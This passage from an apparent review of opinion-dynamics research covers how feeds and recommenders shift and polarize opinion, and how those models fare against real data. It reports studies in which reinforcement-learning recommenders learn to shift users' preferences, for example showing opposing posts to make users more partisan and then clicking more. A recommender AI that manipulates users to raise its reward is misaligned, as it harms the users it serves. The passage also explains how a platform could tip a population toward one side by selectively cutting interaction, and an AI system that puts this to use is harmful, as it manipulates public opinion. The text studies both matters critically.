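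Hata and colleagues then temporarily reduced interaction by 20% in a polarized population with K = 20, α = 3 and d = 0.7. A platform could do this by hiding some posts from followers. The population became one-sided and stayed that way after interaction returned to normal. Temporarily removing 20% of the links had the same effect.

A simplified version with two equal camps shows why. The camps start at about 0.43 and −0.43, and this gap of 0.86 is larger than the tolerance, so they do not influence each other. With 20% less interaction, each camp's opinions would weaken to about 0.26 from neutral, a gap of only 0.53, so the camps come within the tolerance and merge. When full interaction returns, the members of the merged group reinforce one another until their opinions reach about 0.99 on one side, more than twice as far from neutral as either camp was before.

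Hata and colleagues describe this as a ball in a landscape where each valley is a stable state. The cut in interaction removes the polarized valley, so the ball rolls into a one-sided one. Restoring interaction brings the polarized valley back, but the ball stays in the one-sided valley.

With a uniform cut, the platform needs no information about users, but it cannot choose which side wins, because that depends on the opinions and links at the time. A selective cut would let it choose, though it would need to know which side some users were on, which it could often infer from their posts. When Hata and colleagues reduced interaction among supporters by 20% and all other interaction by 10%, the population ended up opposed. Weakening the opponents' links more produced the opposite result. Both versions also worked in simulations on a real Twitter follower network.

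Returning a one-sided population to polarization was harder. Temporarily increasing interaction did not split the population, because the one-sided state remained stable at every interaction strength that allowed polarization. Splitting it required an outside force, such as propaganda, that directly shifted many users' opinions.

These results depend on opinions fading without reinforcement and on like-minded people making one another more extreme. Hata and colleagues acknowledge that polarization usually survives weaker interaction in bounded-confidence and Friedkin–Johnsen models. In the working equation, reducing peer weight can even increase polarization. Suppose two groups have innate opinions of 0 and 1, the weight on innate opinions is a = 0.30, the weight on peers is b = 0.70, and each group gives a tenth of its peer attention to the other. If peer weight is cut by 20% and the weight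 removed is shifted to innate opinions, the gap between the groups grows from 0.68 to 0.80. It returns to 0.68 when the cut ends.

### After the push ends

The working equation has a single resting point for any constant feed, so it predicts that opinions will return fully to where they were once the feed goes back to normal, as long as innate opinions have not drifted. With b = 0.65, a shift of 0.07 falls below 0.01 within five rounds. But the three people in the bounded-confidence example, who have no innate opinions, would stay at 0.525 permanently.

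An opinion shift that persists after the feed's push ends, as also happened in an experiment on X, does not prove that a population has crossed a threshold. The shift may persist because people have no fixed view to return to, because their innate opinions have changed, or because the population has moved into a different stable state. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the size of the push as well as switch it off. In the linear model, doubling the difference between two feeds doubles the shift. If there were a threshold, a push would have almost no effect until it reached a certain size, or would become less effective as it grew.

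An assessor can add a threshold to the estimate by calculating c × d / a for a range of plausible distances. Lasting shifts are harder to include because nobody has established values of K, α and d for a real platform, and opinion models generally fit survey data poorly. The possibility of lasting shifts is a reason not to assume that a brief intervention is harmless, but it is not enough to estimate how far the intervention would move opinion.

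## What a feed trained on engagement does to opinion

The limits on how far a feed can move opinion are the same whether its operator wants to change opinion or only wants clicks, because users respond to the posts and not to the reason for showing them. But an operator with a political goal pushes everyone towards one stance, while a feed that maximizes clicks pushes each person towards whatever that person clicks.

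An engagement feed can change people's opinions just by matching their tastes. If users click more after their opinions change, a system that plans ahead has an incentive to change those opinions.

### One reader and one recommender

Davidson and Ye count the single-reader model of Rossi and colleagues among the first to treat recommendation and opinion as a closed loop. Every article on the news site either fully supports a proposal (u = 1) or fully opposes it (u = 0). The reader follows the working equation, except that her own previous opinion takes the place of her peers':

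x(t+1) = a s + b x(t) + c u(t)

The loop runs as follows.

1. The site shows the reader one supporting and one opposing article, in random order.
2. She clicks on a supporting article with probability x and on an opposing one with probability 1 − x.
3. Each headline shifts her opinion, whether or not she clicks.
4. The site works out what share of each side's articles she has clicked so far.
5. It shows an article from the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε, and one from the other side with probability ε. Then it returns to step 2.

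The small probability ε lets the site detect changes in her taste.

In one simulation by Rossi and colleagues, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, a reader has an innate opinion of s = 0.65, with a = 0.15, b = 0.70, c = 0.15 and ε = 0.05. If the site settles on supporting articles, her opinion averages (a s + c(1 − ε)) / (a + c) = 0.80. If it settles on opposing ones, the average is 0.35. The gap of 0.45 equals the pull, c/(a + c), multiplied by 1 − 2ε.

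Early luck can decide between the two. There is about a 13% chance that she ignores the first supporting article and clicks the first opposing one. If that happens, the site shows her mostly opposing articles, her opinion drifts down, and she becomes more likely to click on them, so the site's mistaken estimate can come true. This can happen only to people whose innate opinion is within c(1 − 2ε)/(2a) of the midpoint. With a = 0.30 and c = 0.05, that range is 0.425 to 0.575. Everyone else ends up with articles from their own side.

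The table shows what happens to the reader if the site settles on supporting articles and varies how many opposing ones it mixes in.

| Opposing articles | Average opinion | Articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.70 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.75 | 68% |
| 5% | 0.80 | 77% |

If her opinion had stayed at 0.65, she would have clicked on only 64% of the articles in the last row's mix. So about half of the site's gain over a random mix comes from predicting her taste and half from changing it, although changing it is not a goal of the site's rule.

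More randomness reduces the effect, but it reduces the site's extra clicks by a larger proportion. For a reader with a neutral innate opinion, the shift is proportional to 1 − 2ε and the extra clicks are proportional to (1 − 2ε)², so halving the shift eliminates three quarters of the extra clicks.

### From one reader to a population

An engagement feed of this kind mainly spreads opinions out. Suppose half of a population has an innate opinion of 0.40 and half has 0.60, with a = 0.30 and c = 0.05, and nobody listens to anyone else. A random mix of articles leaves the halves at 0.41 and 0.59. The engagement feed moves them to 0.35 and 0.65, but the average stays at 0.50. Recommendations can also change individual opinions without changing the distribution across the population, according to a result by Lanzetti and colleagues that *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher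 and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites.

The average does move if one side's articles attract more clicks. Suppose everyone has an innate opinion of 0.47, and the site pools its users' clicks, so that its first estimates are accurate. If both sides' articles are equally appealing, users click on 47% of supporting articles and 53% of opposing ones. The site then shows mostly opposing articles, and everyone settles at 0.41. If livelier headlines raise clicks on supporting articles by a fifth, users click on 56% of them. The site then shows mostly supporting articles instead, and everyone settles at 0.54, so the majority changes sides.

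### One stance for everybody

Sprenger and colleagues model a feed that shows all users the same stance. They measure lost engagement as the sum of squared distances between that stance and users' opinions. They compare a simple controller, which shows the average of current opinions at each step, with a predictive one. The predictive controller uses the network's exact equations to calculate the best plan for the next 50 steps, takes the first step, and then recalculates.

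In 1,000 simulations with 20 users each, planning always produced more engagement, but usually only slightly more. In the sparsest networks, the average user's opinion shifted by 0.5%, while the largest shift exceeded 90% under both controllers. These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would otherwise have held, so a move from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as 100%. Opinions shifted much less in denser networks.

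Planning made a bigger difference in a network with an immovable extremist. Five users had innate opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and very little stubbornness. The sixth stayed fixed at 0 and had no influence on the others. The predictive controller reduced lost engagement by 57% compared with the simple one, and shifted opinions 24.9% further on average. Since the extremist's opinion could not change, the way to suit all six users with one stance was to move the other five toward 0.

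In a simplified version, all five have the same innate opinion, 0.70, and listen only to one another and the feed.

| | a = 0.05, c = 0.20 | a = 0.30, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Feed shows the current average | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Feed plans ahead | 0.23 | 0.68 |

With moderate stubbornness, planning gains the feed almost nothing. Sprenger and colleagues also doubt that a platform could achieve these gains in practice, since it would have to work out how stubborn the extremist is. A personalised feed would not need to bring the six together, because it could show the extremist different posts.

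### When the engagement reward is too large

A designer could try to prevent harmful shifts by including opinions in the feed's objective. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* calculates how large the engagement reward can be before such safeguards fail. Opinions lie on either side of a neutral 0, and each user receives a separate recommendation u_i on each topic. On a single topic, opinions change continuously:

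dx_i/dt = Σ_j l_ij (x_j − x_i) + g_i (s_i − x_i) + (u_i − x_i)

Here l_ij is how strongly person j influences person i, and g_i is how strongly the innate opinion pulls on person i. The full model adds a term for links between topics, since someone's view on taxes may affect their view on welfare.

The feed chooses recommendations to minimize an objective totaled over all future time. The objective has five parts, each with a weight the designer sets.

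| Part of the cost | Purpose |
|---|---|
| −w_EN x u | Rewards engagement, by lowering the cost when the recommendation and the opinion are on the same side |
| w_P x² | Penalizes polarization, as distance from neutral |
| w_D (x − x_free)² | Keeps opinions stable, near where they would settle without the feed |
| w_EX u² | Penalizes strong or frequent recommendations |
| w_F (u_i − u_j)², for linked users | Limits differences between the recommendations that linked users receive |

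The paper lists cross-user diversity among the platform's concerns, but the last part makes linked users' recommendations more alike.

The engagement term favours extremes. A post at 0.2 shown to a user at 0.2 scores 0.04, while a post at 1 shown to a user at 1 scores 1, although both match perfectly. Rossi and colleagues also assume that people with extreme opinions click more. The measure used by Sprenger and colleagues doesn't favour extremes this way, so the danger depends partly on whether extreme users actually engage more.

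The safe limit is easy to derive for one user and one topic, with x_free at 0. The recommendation with the lowest immediate cost is u = w_EN x / (2 w_EX). Substituting it into the cost leaves

(w_P + w_D − w_EN² / (4 w_EX)) × x²

If the bracket is negative, the cost falls as the user becomes more extreme. The objective therefore discourages extremity only if

w_P + w_D > w_EN² / (4 w_EX)

If the designer doubles the engagement reward, they must quadruple the penalties. With many users and topics, the paper proves that the condition is sufficient if it holds for the largest engagement weight and the smallest value of each penalty weight.

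With w_EN = 6 and w_EX = 1, the penalties must exceed 9. If they are exactly 9, the engagement reward cancels them. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, the feed then shows the user a stance three times as extreme as their current opinion, and if g = 1, the opinion grows without limit. In another example, the penalties are 8 on one topic and 10 on another, and no best policy exists because every policy can be slightly improved.

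When the condition is not met, the guarantee no longer holds, but the user's opinion does not always run away. For example, with w_EN = 3 and penalties exactly at the new limit of 2.25, the feed shows content at 1.5 times the user's opinion, and the pull of the innate opinion is still strong enough to bring the user back to neutral.

Opinions also cannot grow without limit on a real scale, and the paper acknowledges that it puts no limits on recommendations. If the recommended stance could not go beyond 1, the user in the runaway example would stop at 0.5, because the feed and the innate opinion pull equally hard. An excessive engagement reward would therefore move people only as far as the feed's pull allows.

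Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add a penalty, w_C (u − x)², for recommending posts far from the user's current view. For one user, their revised condition rearranges to

4(w_P + w_D) w_EX − w_EN² + 4 w_C (w_P + w_D + w_EX − w_EN) > 0

The new penalty therefore helps only if the engagement weight is less than w_P + w_D + w_EX. Above that sum, no amount of closeness to users' current views makes up for a weak penalty on extremity.

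### Recommenders that use the network

Even a feed with safe weights is hard to build, because the best recommendation for one user may depend on everyone's opinions. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* develops feeds that use only selected users' opinions, though they perform somewhat worse. It also describes a design by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that balances engagement against polarization using click data as it arrives.

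*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. The feed averages the opinions of the user and everyone whose influence can reach that user in at most d links, then offers the five creators closest to that average rather than to the user's own opinion. In the model, creators also adapt to their audiences, so users and creators can drift together into clusters.

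In a simulation of 600 users and 50 creators, ordinary personalization (d = 0) led users to form distinct clusters around creators. With d = 6, clustering fell, but so did satisfaction, measured by how close posts were to users' opinions. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high. A second test compared d = 0 and d = 3 on a Facebook network of 4,039 people. Their opinions were invented and were similar within each community.

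A feed can still influence opinions when clustering falls. If a user at 0.80 has a neighbourhood average of 0.50, the feed now pulls that user towards 0.50. With a pull of 1/7, a constant feed stance of 0.50 lowers the user's final opinion by about 0.04 compared with a stance of 0.80. An assessor should therefore measure the shift in opinion as well as the clustering.

### Systems that gain by changing users

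The site in Rossi and colleagues' model follows the same rule whether or not its articles affect the reader. But reinforcement learning could produce a system that takes advantage of its effect on users. In this method, software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a long period, including actions that are rewarded only later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that a recommendation can change a user's interests, and that those interests affect later clicks, which are part of the system's reward. If some interests lead to more clicks than others, the system can increase its reward by producing those interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits this opportunity if it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have taught it to make if recommendations had no effect on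 preferences.

The test used five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on their own side's posts, to a maximum of 75%.

For the left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the posts to learn what each user liked. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which got few clicks. It then switched to left-wing posts and got clicks from a user who had become more partisan. It exploited its influence on every simulated user except the centrist.

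Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing the strong left user eight right-wing posts raises the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to 75%. Those eight posts get 0.8 clicks on average, while eight left-wing posts would have gotten 3.2. The next 14 posts, all left-wing, get 10.5 clicks instead of 5.6, for a net gain of 2.5 clicks over the 22 posts. A system that maximizes only the next click would never show the right-wing posts, because this user is less likely to click on them.

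The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find such a strategy, but not that it would work on people. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulated users, citing research on exposure to opposing views, and they describe their version as greatly simplified. In the working equation, right-wing posts would make a left-wing user more moderate, and the same strategy would lose clicks.

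*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) identifies an incentive to shift users' preferences that does not require backfire. Some preferences are easier to satisfy, because more content suits them or because people who hold them strongly engage more. In the paper's simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender, which aimed only at immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

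Short-sightedness is thus only a partial safeguard. Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a recommender would shift users' preferences before a platform deploys it. They train a model on past clicks to estimate these shifts, and compare them with a "safe" path, such as the change under random recommendations. They then penalize the recommender by the amount by which users' engagement exceeds what the same items would have earned if preferences had followed the safe path.

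By this measure, reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender, which did 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty. The trained model predicted shifts almost as well as the true equations did. But the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The approach can also penalize harmless changes, such as new interests that people have good reasons to develop.

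Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly point out that if a fix rewards a system according to the user's original preferences, someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

### How far platforms plan ahead

The incentive matters only if platforms train their feeds on long-term results. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube, Meta and others that produced significant gains in real use. But De Pasquale and colleagues, writing in May 2026, describe such methods as "largely experimental" and not yet widely deployed. Both accounts can be true if a few large companies use these methods in parts of their systems.

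De Pasquale and colleagues also report that sparse data and delayed feedback make it hard to optimize for outcomes such as user retention. X's published score has no term for the user's later behaviour.

A platform could still end up choosing a feed that changes its users, even if none of its software plans ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe work by Krueger and colleagues on population-based training, which trains many versions of a system side by side and keeps the most successful. A company does something similar when it tests several ranking formulas for months and keeps the one with the highest engagement. If one formula gets more engagement because it changes users, the company may choose it without knowing why it did better. An assessor should therefore ask how long a platform's tests run and which results decide the winner, as well as whether its feed uses reinforcement learning.

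### Users who notice and click less

Users may respond to an unwelcome influence by clicking less. In the model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, a recommendation affects users directly only if they click on it. Otherwise, its weight passes to their innate opinion and their peers:

- after a click, x = a s + b × peer average + c u;
- without a click, x = (a s + b × peer average) / (a + b).

A reactive user compares their current opinion with their innate one after each step. If the gap has reached a set tolerance, the user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would push the user past the tolerance, the probability of clicking falls to zero. The rule never raises the probability, and as long as the probability stays above any given level, a long enough run of clicks will eventually occur, take the user past the tolerance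 and trigger another cut.

A user who stops clicking doesn't return to their innate opinion, because their friends keep clicking. Suppose everyone has an innate opinion of 0.40, the feed shows full support, and the weights on innate opinion, friends' opinions and the feed are a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. People who always click settle at 0.50. A single user who stops settles at (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.50) / 0.9 = 0.44, so 44% of the shift remains. In general, the remaining share is b/(a + b), which rises to 68% with a = 0.30 and b = 0.65. Users would reduce the shift more by stopping together. If half of an evenly mixed population stopped clicking, the average shift in the first example would fall by about half.

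Giving up the feed also means giving up content the user enjoys. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that reacting is worthwhile only for people who care enough about keeping their opinions relative to how much they benefit from the content. Users must also notice the change. With a tolerance of 0.15, nobody in the example would react, because even constant clicking shifts opinion by only 0.10.

How much protection users gain depends mostly on whether posts can influence people who don't click. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that posts influence only people who click, while Rossi and colleagues assume that reading a headline is enough. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for a typical feed, since many social media posts are short enough to read without a click. If it holds, users would have to scroll less, not just click less, to reduce the feed's direct influence.

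## Measuring stubbornness and testing the models on people

Researchers have no reliable measurements of a, b and c for the users of a real platform, so the earlier examples used invented values. Experiments on small discussion groups support the general form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The evidence from online data is much weaker, and related models have failed to predict how national opinion changes from one survey to the next.

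### Why two measurements are not enough

Asking people for their opinions before and after one round of discussion is not enough to measure their stubbornness. Suppose Hana starts at 0.20, the people she attends to stay at 0.60, and after one round she is at 0.32. She has covered 30% of the gap, so she gives other people a weight of 0.3. The remaining 0.7 could be weight on her innate opinion, which stays fixed and keeps pulling her back, or on her current opinion, which changes from round to round. Both opinions are 0.20 at the start, so the first round can't show how much weight she gives each.

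| Weight on innate opinion | Weight on own current opinion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

An experimenter who stopped after one round could not tell whether Hana would never move again or would end up agreeing with everyone else.

Waiting until opinions settle solves this problem but creates another. If w is the share of her peer attention that Hana gives to herself, she settles at

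(a s + b(1 − w) × average of the others) / (a + b(1 − w))

This depends only on the ratio of a to b(1 − w). If Hana settles at 0.32, her weights on her innate opinion and on other people could be 0.7 and 0.3, or they could be 0.07 and 0.03, with the other 0.90 on her current opinion. In the second case she would reach 0.32 much more slowly. Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues (2020), in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks*, explain that initial and final opinions can never resolve this ambiguity, because they contain no information about the rate of interaction. Resolving it requires knowing people's stubbornness in advance or assuming something about their self-weights.

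The ambiguity can badly distort an estimate that takes a and c from different studies, unless both weights refer to the same length of time. Suppose one study records only settled opinions and reports a = 0.7, while another finds that a feed has a weight of c = 0.01 per day. Combining them gives a pull, c/(a + c), of 1.4%. If people's stubbornness per day is really 0.07, the pull is 12.5%.

Inferring who influences whom is even harder. According to Ravazzi and colleagues, even if everyone's stubbornness is known, finding a unique influence matrix W from settled opinions generally takes at least as many independent issues as there are people. That is feasible for a group of four but not for a platform. They instead assume that each person attends to only a few others, and look for the network with the fewest links that fits the data. The standard guarantee for this kind of method requires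 roughly twice as many issues as a person has links, so someone influenced by 300 accounts would have to give opinions on about 600 issues.

Some data contain no information about influence. If everyone starts in agreement, nobody's opinion changes, whatever the weights are. If nobody is stubborn, many different networks lead to the same consensus.

Recording opinions at every round would remove much of the ambiguity, because researchers could fit the equation to each step. But Ravazzi and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot observe when people interact, and that losing one person's data may mean restarting the experiment.

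### What "for" and "against" can rule out

Online records are usually less detailed than this. A post may show only which side its author is on, and many people post just a few times. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check which versions of the model such a record rules out.

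1. Estimate the influence network, and list a grid of possible stubbornness levels and starting opinions.
2. Run the model for each combination, recording everyone above 0.5 as "for" and everyone else as "against".
3. Compare the results with the real record, allowing some mismatches and an extra margin for the coarseness of the grid.
4. If no combination fits, reject the whole range that the grid covers.

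Suppose everyone Ana attends to is recorded as "for", but she stays "against". If she gives no weight to her own current opinion, her stubbornness must be above zero, because otherwise she would adopt her contacts' average, which is at least 0.5. The labels alone don't narrow it much further, but if her contacts are known to be at full support, her stubbornness must be above 0.5.

A match is therefore much weaker evidence than a failure. Xing and colleagues simulated ten people over nine steps, allowing only two possible starting opinions and four levels of stubbornness, and found that several combinations of these could produce the same record. Their method also needs a good estimate of the network and a population with few people near 0.5. They tested it only on simulated data.

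### Experiments on small groups

Friedkin and Johnsen avoided much of the inference problem by asking people who had influenced them. In an experiment that Ravazzi and colleagues describe, 30 groups of four people discussed 15 dilemmas about risk. In one dilemma, the choice was between putting an inheritance into safe investments with low returns and putting it into riskier ones that might pay much more. Each person gave the minimum confidence, from 0 to 1, they would need to choose the risky option. After 15 minutes of discussion, they gave their final opinions. Each person also divided a set of chips between themselves and the other members to show how much each had influenced them.

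The researchers used the chips to set the model's weights and then compared its predictions with the final opinions. Ravazzi and colleagues describe the two as close. This is a meaningful test because the weights came from the participants' own reports and were not fitted to the final opinions. However, people may not know what influenced them, and those who have just changed their minds may allocate the chips to match that change.

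It would also be a mistake to apply the stubbornness measured in these groups to a social media feed. The participants discussed hypothetical choices and had formed their initial opinions only minutes earlier. The experiment can't show how strongly a political view held for years would pull someone back after a month of one-sided posts.

*How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) studies questions that have a correct answer. Earlier experiments had mixed findings on when groups agree on the truth and when they abandon it, and the paper presents evidence that a general model of opinion dynamics helps explain them. Friedkin and Bullo also describe the Friedkin–Johnsen model as the only one tested in a sustained series of experiments on people, as Ristache and colleagues note. That is a good reason to prefer it to the alternatives, although it does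 not settle the values of a and b.

### Averaging or Bayesian learning

The model also assumes that people average what they hear. An ideal reasoner would instead use Bayes' rule to work out how much each message adds to what they already know. Suppose Ben and Dora both hear a rumour from Ann and repeat it to Carl. If Carl knows where they heard it and uses Bayes' rule, he treats it as one piece of evidence, but if he averages, he counts it twice.

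Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri tested simple averaging against Bayesian learning as accounts of how people behave. *Networks* (2016) groups their work with experiments by two other teams and reports that people's behaviour was more compatible with averaging. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) cites an early version of their test and an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues as evidence for averaging.

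This finding suggests that people are easier to steer than ideal reasoners would be. A feed that shows the same stance every day keeps influencing someone who averages the opinions they see, whereas a Bayesian who recognised the repetition would soon stop responding. The experiments support the part of the equation that averages peers' opinions, but they provide little evidence about the size of a because they study learning, where people have little reason to defend a prior view.

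### Estimates from online data

Researchers can study far more people on social media than in a laboratory, but they have to infer people's opinions from their behavior. *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (2020) examines three snapshots of 1,660,927 users of VKontakte (VK), Russia's most popular social network. A machine-learning method gave each user an opinion score between 0 and 1 based on the accounts they subscribed to, on the assumption that subscriptions reflect political views. The study looked at when users' opinions changed and by how much.

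Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Dynamical System for Twitter Analysis*, object that this approach assumes people with similar opinions react the same way to similar influences. The approach can therefore describe an average pattern, but it can't identify which users are stubborn or whom they listen to.

A more recent analysis raises doubts about whether the VK data reveal influence at all. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fitted models of influence to 15 datasets, including 5,067 changes of opinion on VK, and compared them with a random walk, in which opinions drift by chance and other people have no effect. On the VK data, no rule for how people respond to one another predicted changes noticeably better than the random walk. VK users may still influence one another, but the effect is too weak, or the measure of opinion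 too noisy, for these models to detect it.

Thompson and colleagues also show why some estimates of influence are too low. In most models, people respond to everyone they follow, but real users see only some of those accounts' posts and ignore many of them. If people respond to half of what they see, and move 40% of the way towards it when they do, a model that leaves out attention will give an estimate of 20%. In one simulation where people responded to one contact at a time, averaging over all their contacts lowered the estimated strength of influence by 59%. Including attention improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets.

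Assessors shouldn't treat a low response rate as high stubbornness. Someone who ignores four posts out of five but keeps whatever they absorb from the fifth changes their opinion slowly, but can still be brought all the way to the opinion the feed promotes. That person belongs in the bottom row of Hana's table. The models that Thompson and colleagues fitted include no innate opinion, so their response rates can't be converted into values of a.

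Those rates do show that influence depends on the source. In one reanalysed experiment, people estimated a position on a screen and then saw another estimate from a source described as 20%, 50% or 80% reliable. The estimated chance of responding was 0.45 for the least reliable source and 0.81 for the most reliable. The feed weight c probably varies in the same way, depending on whose posts the feed shows.

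Xiao and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the behaviour of politically active Twitter accounts during 2020. Measuring a user's starting opinion well mattered more than the choice of rule for updating it, and users rarely switched between liberal and conservative positions. This stability isn't enough to show that users are stubborn, because a user with no stubbornness would also keep their position if everyone they followed already agreed with them.

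### When similarity looks like influence

Two people who are linked often hold similar opinions, and their opinions often change together. They may be influencing each other, but people also choose friends who resemble them, a tendency called homophily, and friends often read the same news.

Suppose Sam and his friends are all at 0.40. A news report moves the friends to 0.60 on Monday, and Sam reads the same report and moves to 0.60 on Tuesday. They haven't influenced one another, but a model fitted to these opinions would assign all of Sam's weight to his friends. An assessor who used that result would set b to 1 when its true value might be 0.

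Homophily can create the same illusion. Suppose Sam's opinion rises from 0.40 to 0.58 for his own reasons, and he then follows Lee, who is at 0.60. A researcher who records who follows whom only at the end will see that Sam moved towards someone he follows. Recording links before opinions change helps with this case but not with shared news.

These errors don't always exaggerate influence. Thompson and colleagues point out that if events push everyone's opinions one way while friends pull weakly the other way, a model that ignores the events may make it look as if friends repel one another.

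Measuring opinion through subscriptions is harder when studying feeds, because a feed can recommend the accounts used for the measurement. If a user subscribes to a recommended political account out of curiosity, their estimated opinion changes even if their real opinion does not. The VK researchers kept the accounts they used to measure opinion separate from the users they studied. This prevented a friendship between two users from directly changing either one's score, but it would not prevent a recommendation from doing so.

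### Predicting the European Social Survey

If the models describe how opinions change, they might be able to predict the next national survey from the last one. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tested four models this way:

- the Deffuant model, a bounded-confidence model in which people meet in pairs;
- the Hegselmann–Krause model, a bounded-confidence model in which everyone updates at once;
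- the ED model, whose rule comes from experimental data;
- the Duggins model, which adds psychological traits such as intolerance and conformity.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model was not among them.

For each model, Moor-Smith and Carpentras chose the settings that best predicted each early wave of data from the one before. They kept the later waves for validation, again giving the model one real wave and asking it to predict the next. The error was the average distance that answers would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. They compared this with a baseline that simply copies the previous wave:

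explained variance = 1 − (model's total error / baseline's total error)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than predicting no change scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The researchers first checked the method on simulated data. They used each model to generate 100 datasets of 1,000 people over ten time steps, then fitted the settings to the first five steps. When opinions changed enough, the fitted settings predicted about as well as the true ones, and small amounts of added noise did little harm for three of the models. The Duggins model was the exception, because it is so random that 72% of runs did worse than the baseline even with the true settings.

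The real data came from the European Social Survey, which had completed eleven rounds between 2002 and 2024. Answers to most questions changed little, so Moor-Smith and Carpentras selected six questions whose answers had changed more: trust in other people in Hungary, happiness and religiousness in Portugal, attitudes to immigration in the UK, trust in the United Nations in Slovenia, and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. They do not state which rounds they used for calibration, but their general example of the method calibrates on 2010 to 2015 and then predicts 2017 from 2016.

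Explained variance was around zero for all four models, and none consistently beat the baseline. In most cases, the best settings calibration could find "froze" the model, either by reducing the number of conversations almost to none or by narrowing the range of acceptable opinions until nobody influenced anybody.

#### Whether the models or the test failed

Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinion does not follow any of these four models, though they caution against extending this conclusion to every model. The conclusion seems fair for forecasting, so an assessor should not use such a model to predict what a country will think in two years.

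The test is less informative about whether people influence one another as the models assume. The survey interviews different people each time and doesn't record who knows whom, so the models had no real network to use. They also couldn't represent a war, a recession or an election. In the simulated data, conversation was the main cause of change, so the method's success there doesn't show that it could detect the effect of conversation among larger outside causes.

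Sampling error adds to the problem. Average answers to the selected questions had changed by a total of at least 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.03 between consecutive rounds. If each round interviewed 1,500 people whose answers were spread evenly across the scale, the averages from two rounds would typically differ by about 0.01 even if opinion had not changed.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model would probably have predicted no change too. Once opinions have settled in this model, they move only if innate opinions or the feed change, and the survey records neither. Matching the no-change baseline would therefore not have been evidence for or against the model.

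To judge a feed, a model must instead predict how far opinion would differ under two feeds if everything else stayed the same. A model could get that difference right without being able to forecast the level of opinion, but the survey test provides no evidence that any model does. According to Xiao and colleagues, studies using another international survey found that most models drift too readily towards consensus.

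Starnini and colleagues describe the common survey format as whole numbers from 0 to 10, so one step is 0.1 of the scale. Many of the shifts calculated in earlier sections are smaller than that. A survey could detect them in the average of a large sample, but not reliably in one person's answers.

### Digital twins made from language models

Some researchers are replacing the equations with language models that simulate real users. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) built "digital twins" of two Twitter networks, one with about 700 users who discussed COVID-19 and one with about 500 who discussed the 2020 US election. For each user, they gave the language model Mistral-7B a profile based on the user's past tweets, a record of the user's earlier opinions, and the opinions and posts of linked users, and had it generate the user's next opinion.

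Berjawi and colleagues built the profiles from the first 70% of the period and predicted opinions over the rest. The table shows the average error per user on a scale from −1 to 1, so halving the figures converts them to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Model | COVID-19 | US election |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Twin without other users' opinions and posts | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| Twin without memory | 0.265 | 0.216 |
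| Twin without user profiles | 0.380 | 0.299 |
| Hegselmann–Krause | 0.309 | 0.312 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.329 | 0.352 |
| DeGroot | 0.412 | 0.352 |
| Deffuant | 0.454 | 0.414 |

The full twin had less than half the error of the best classical model on COVID-19, and well under half on the election. But most of its advantage seems to come from having more information about each user. The twin still beat every classical model when it had no information from other users, but without profiles it did worse than two of them on COVID-19 and only slightly better than the best one on the election. The classical models never had this personal information, so the comparison does not show how well each approach represents influence.

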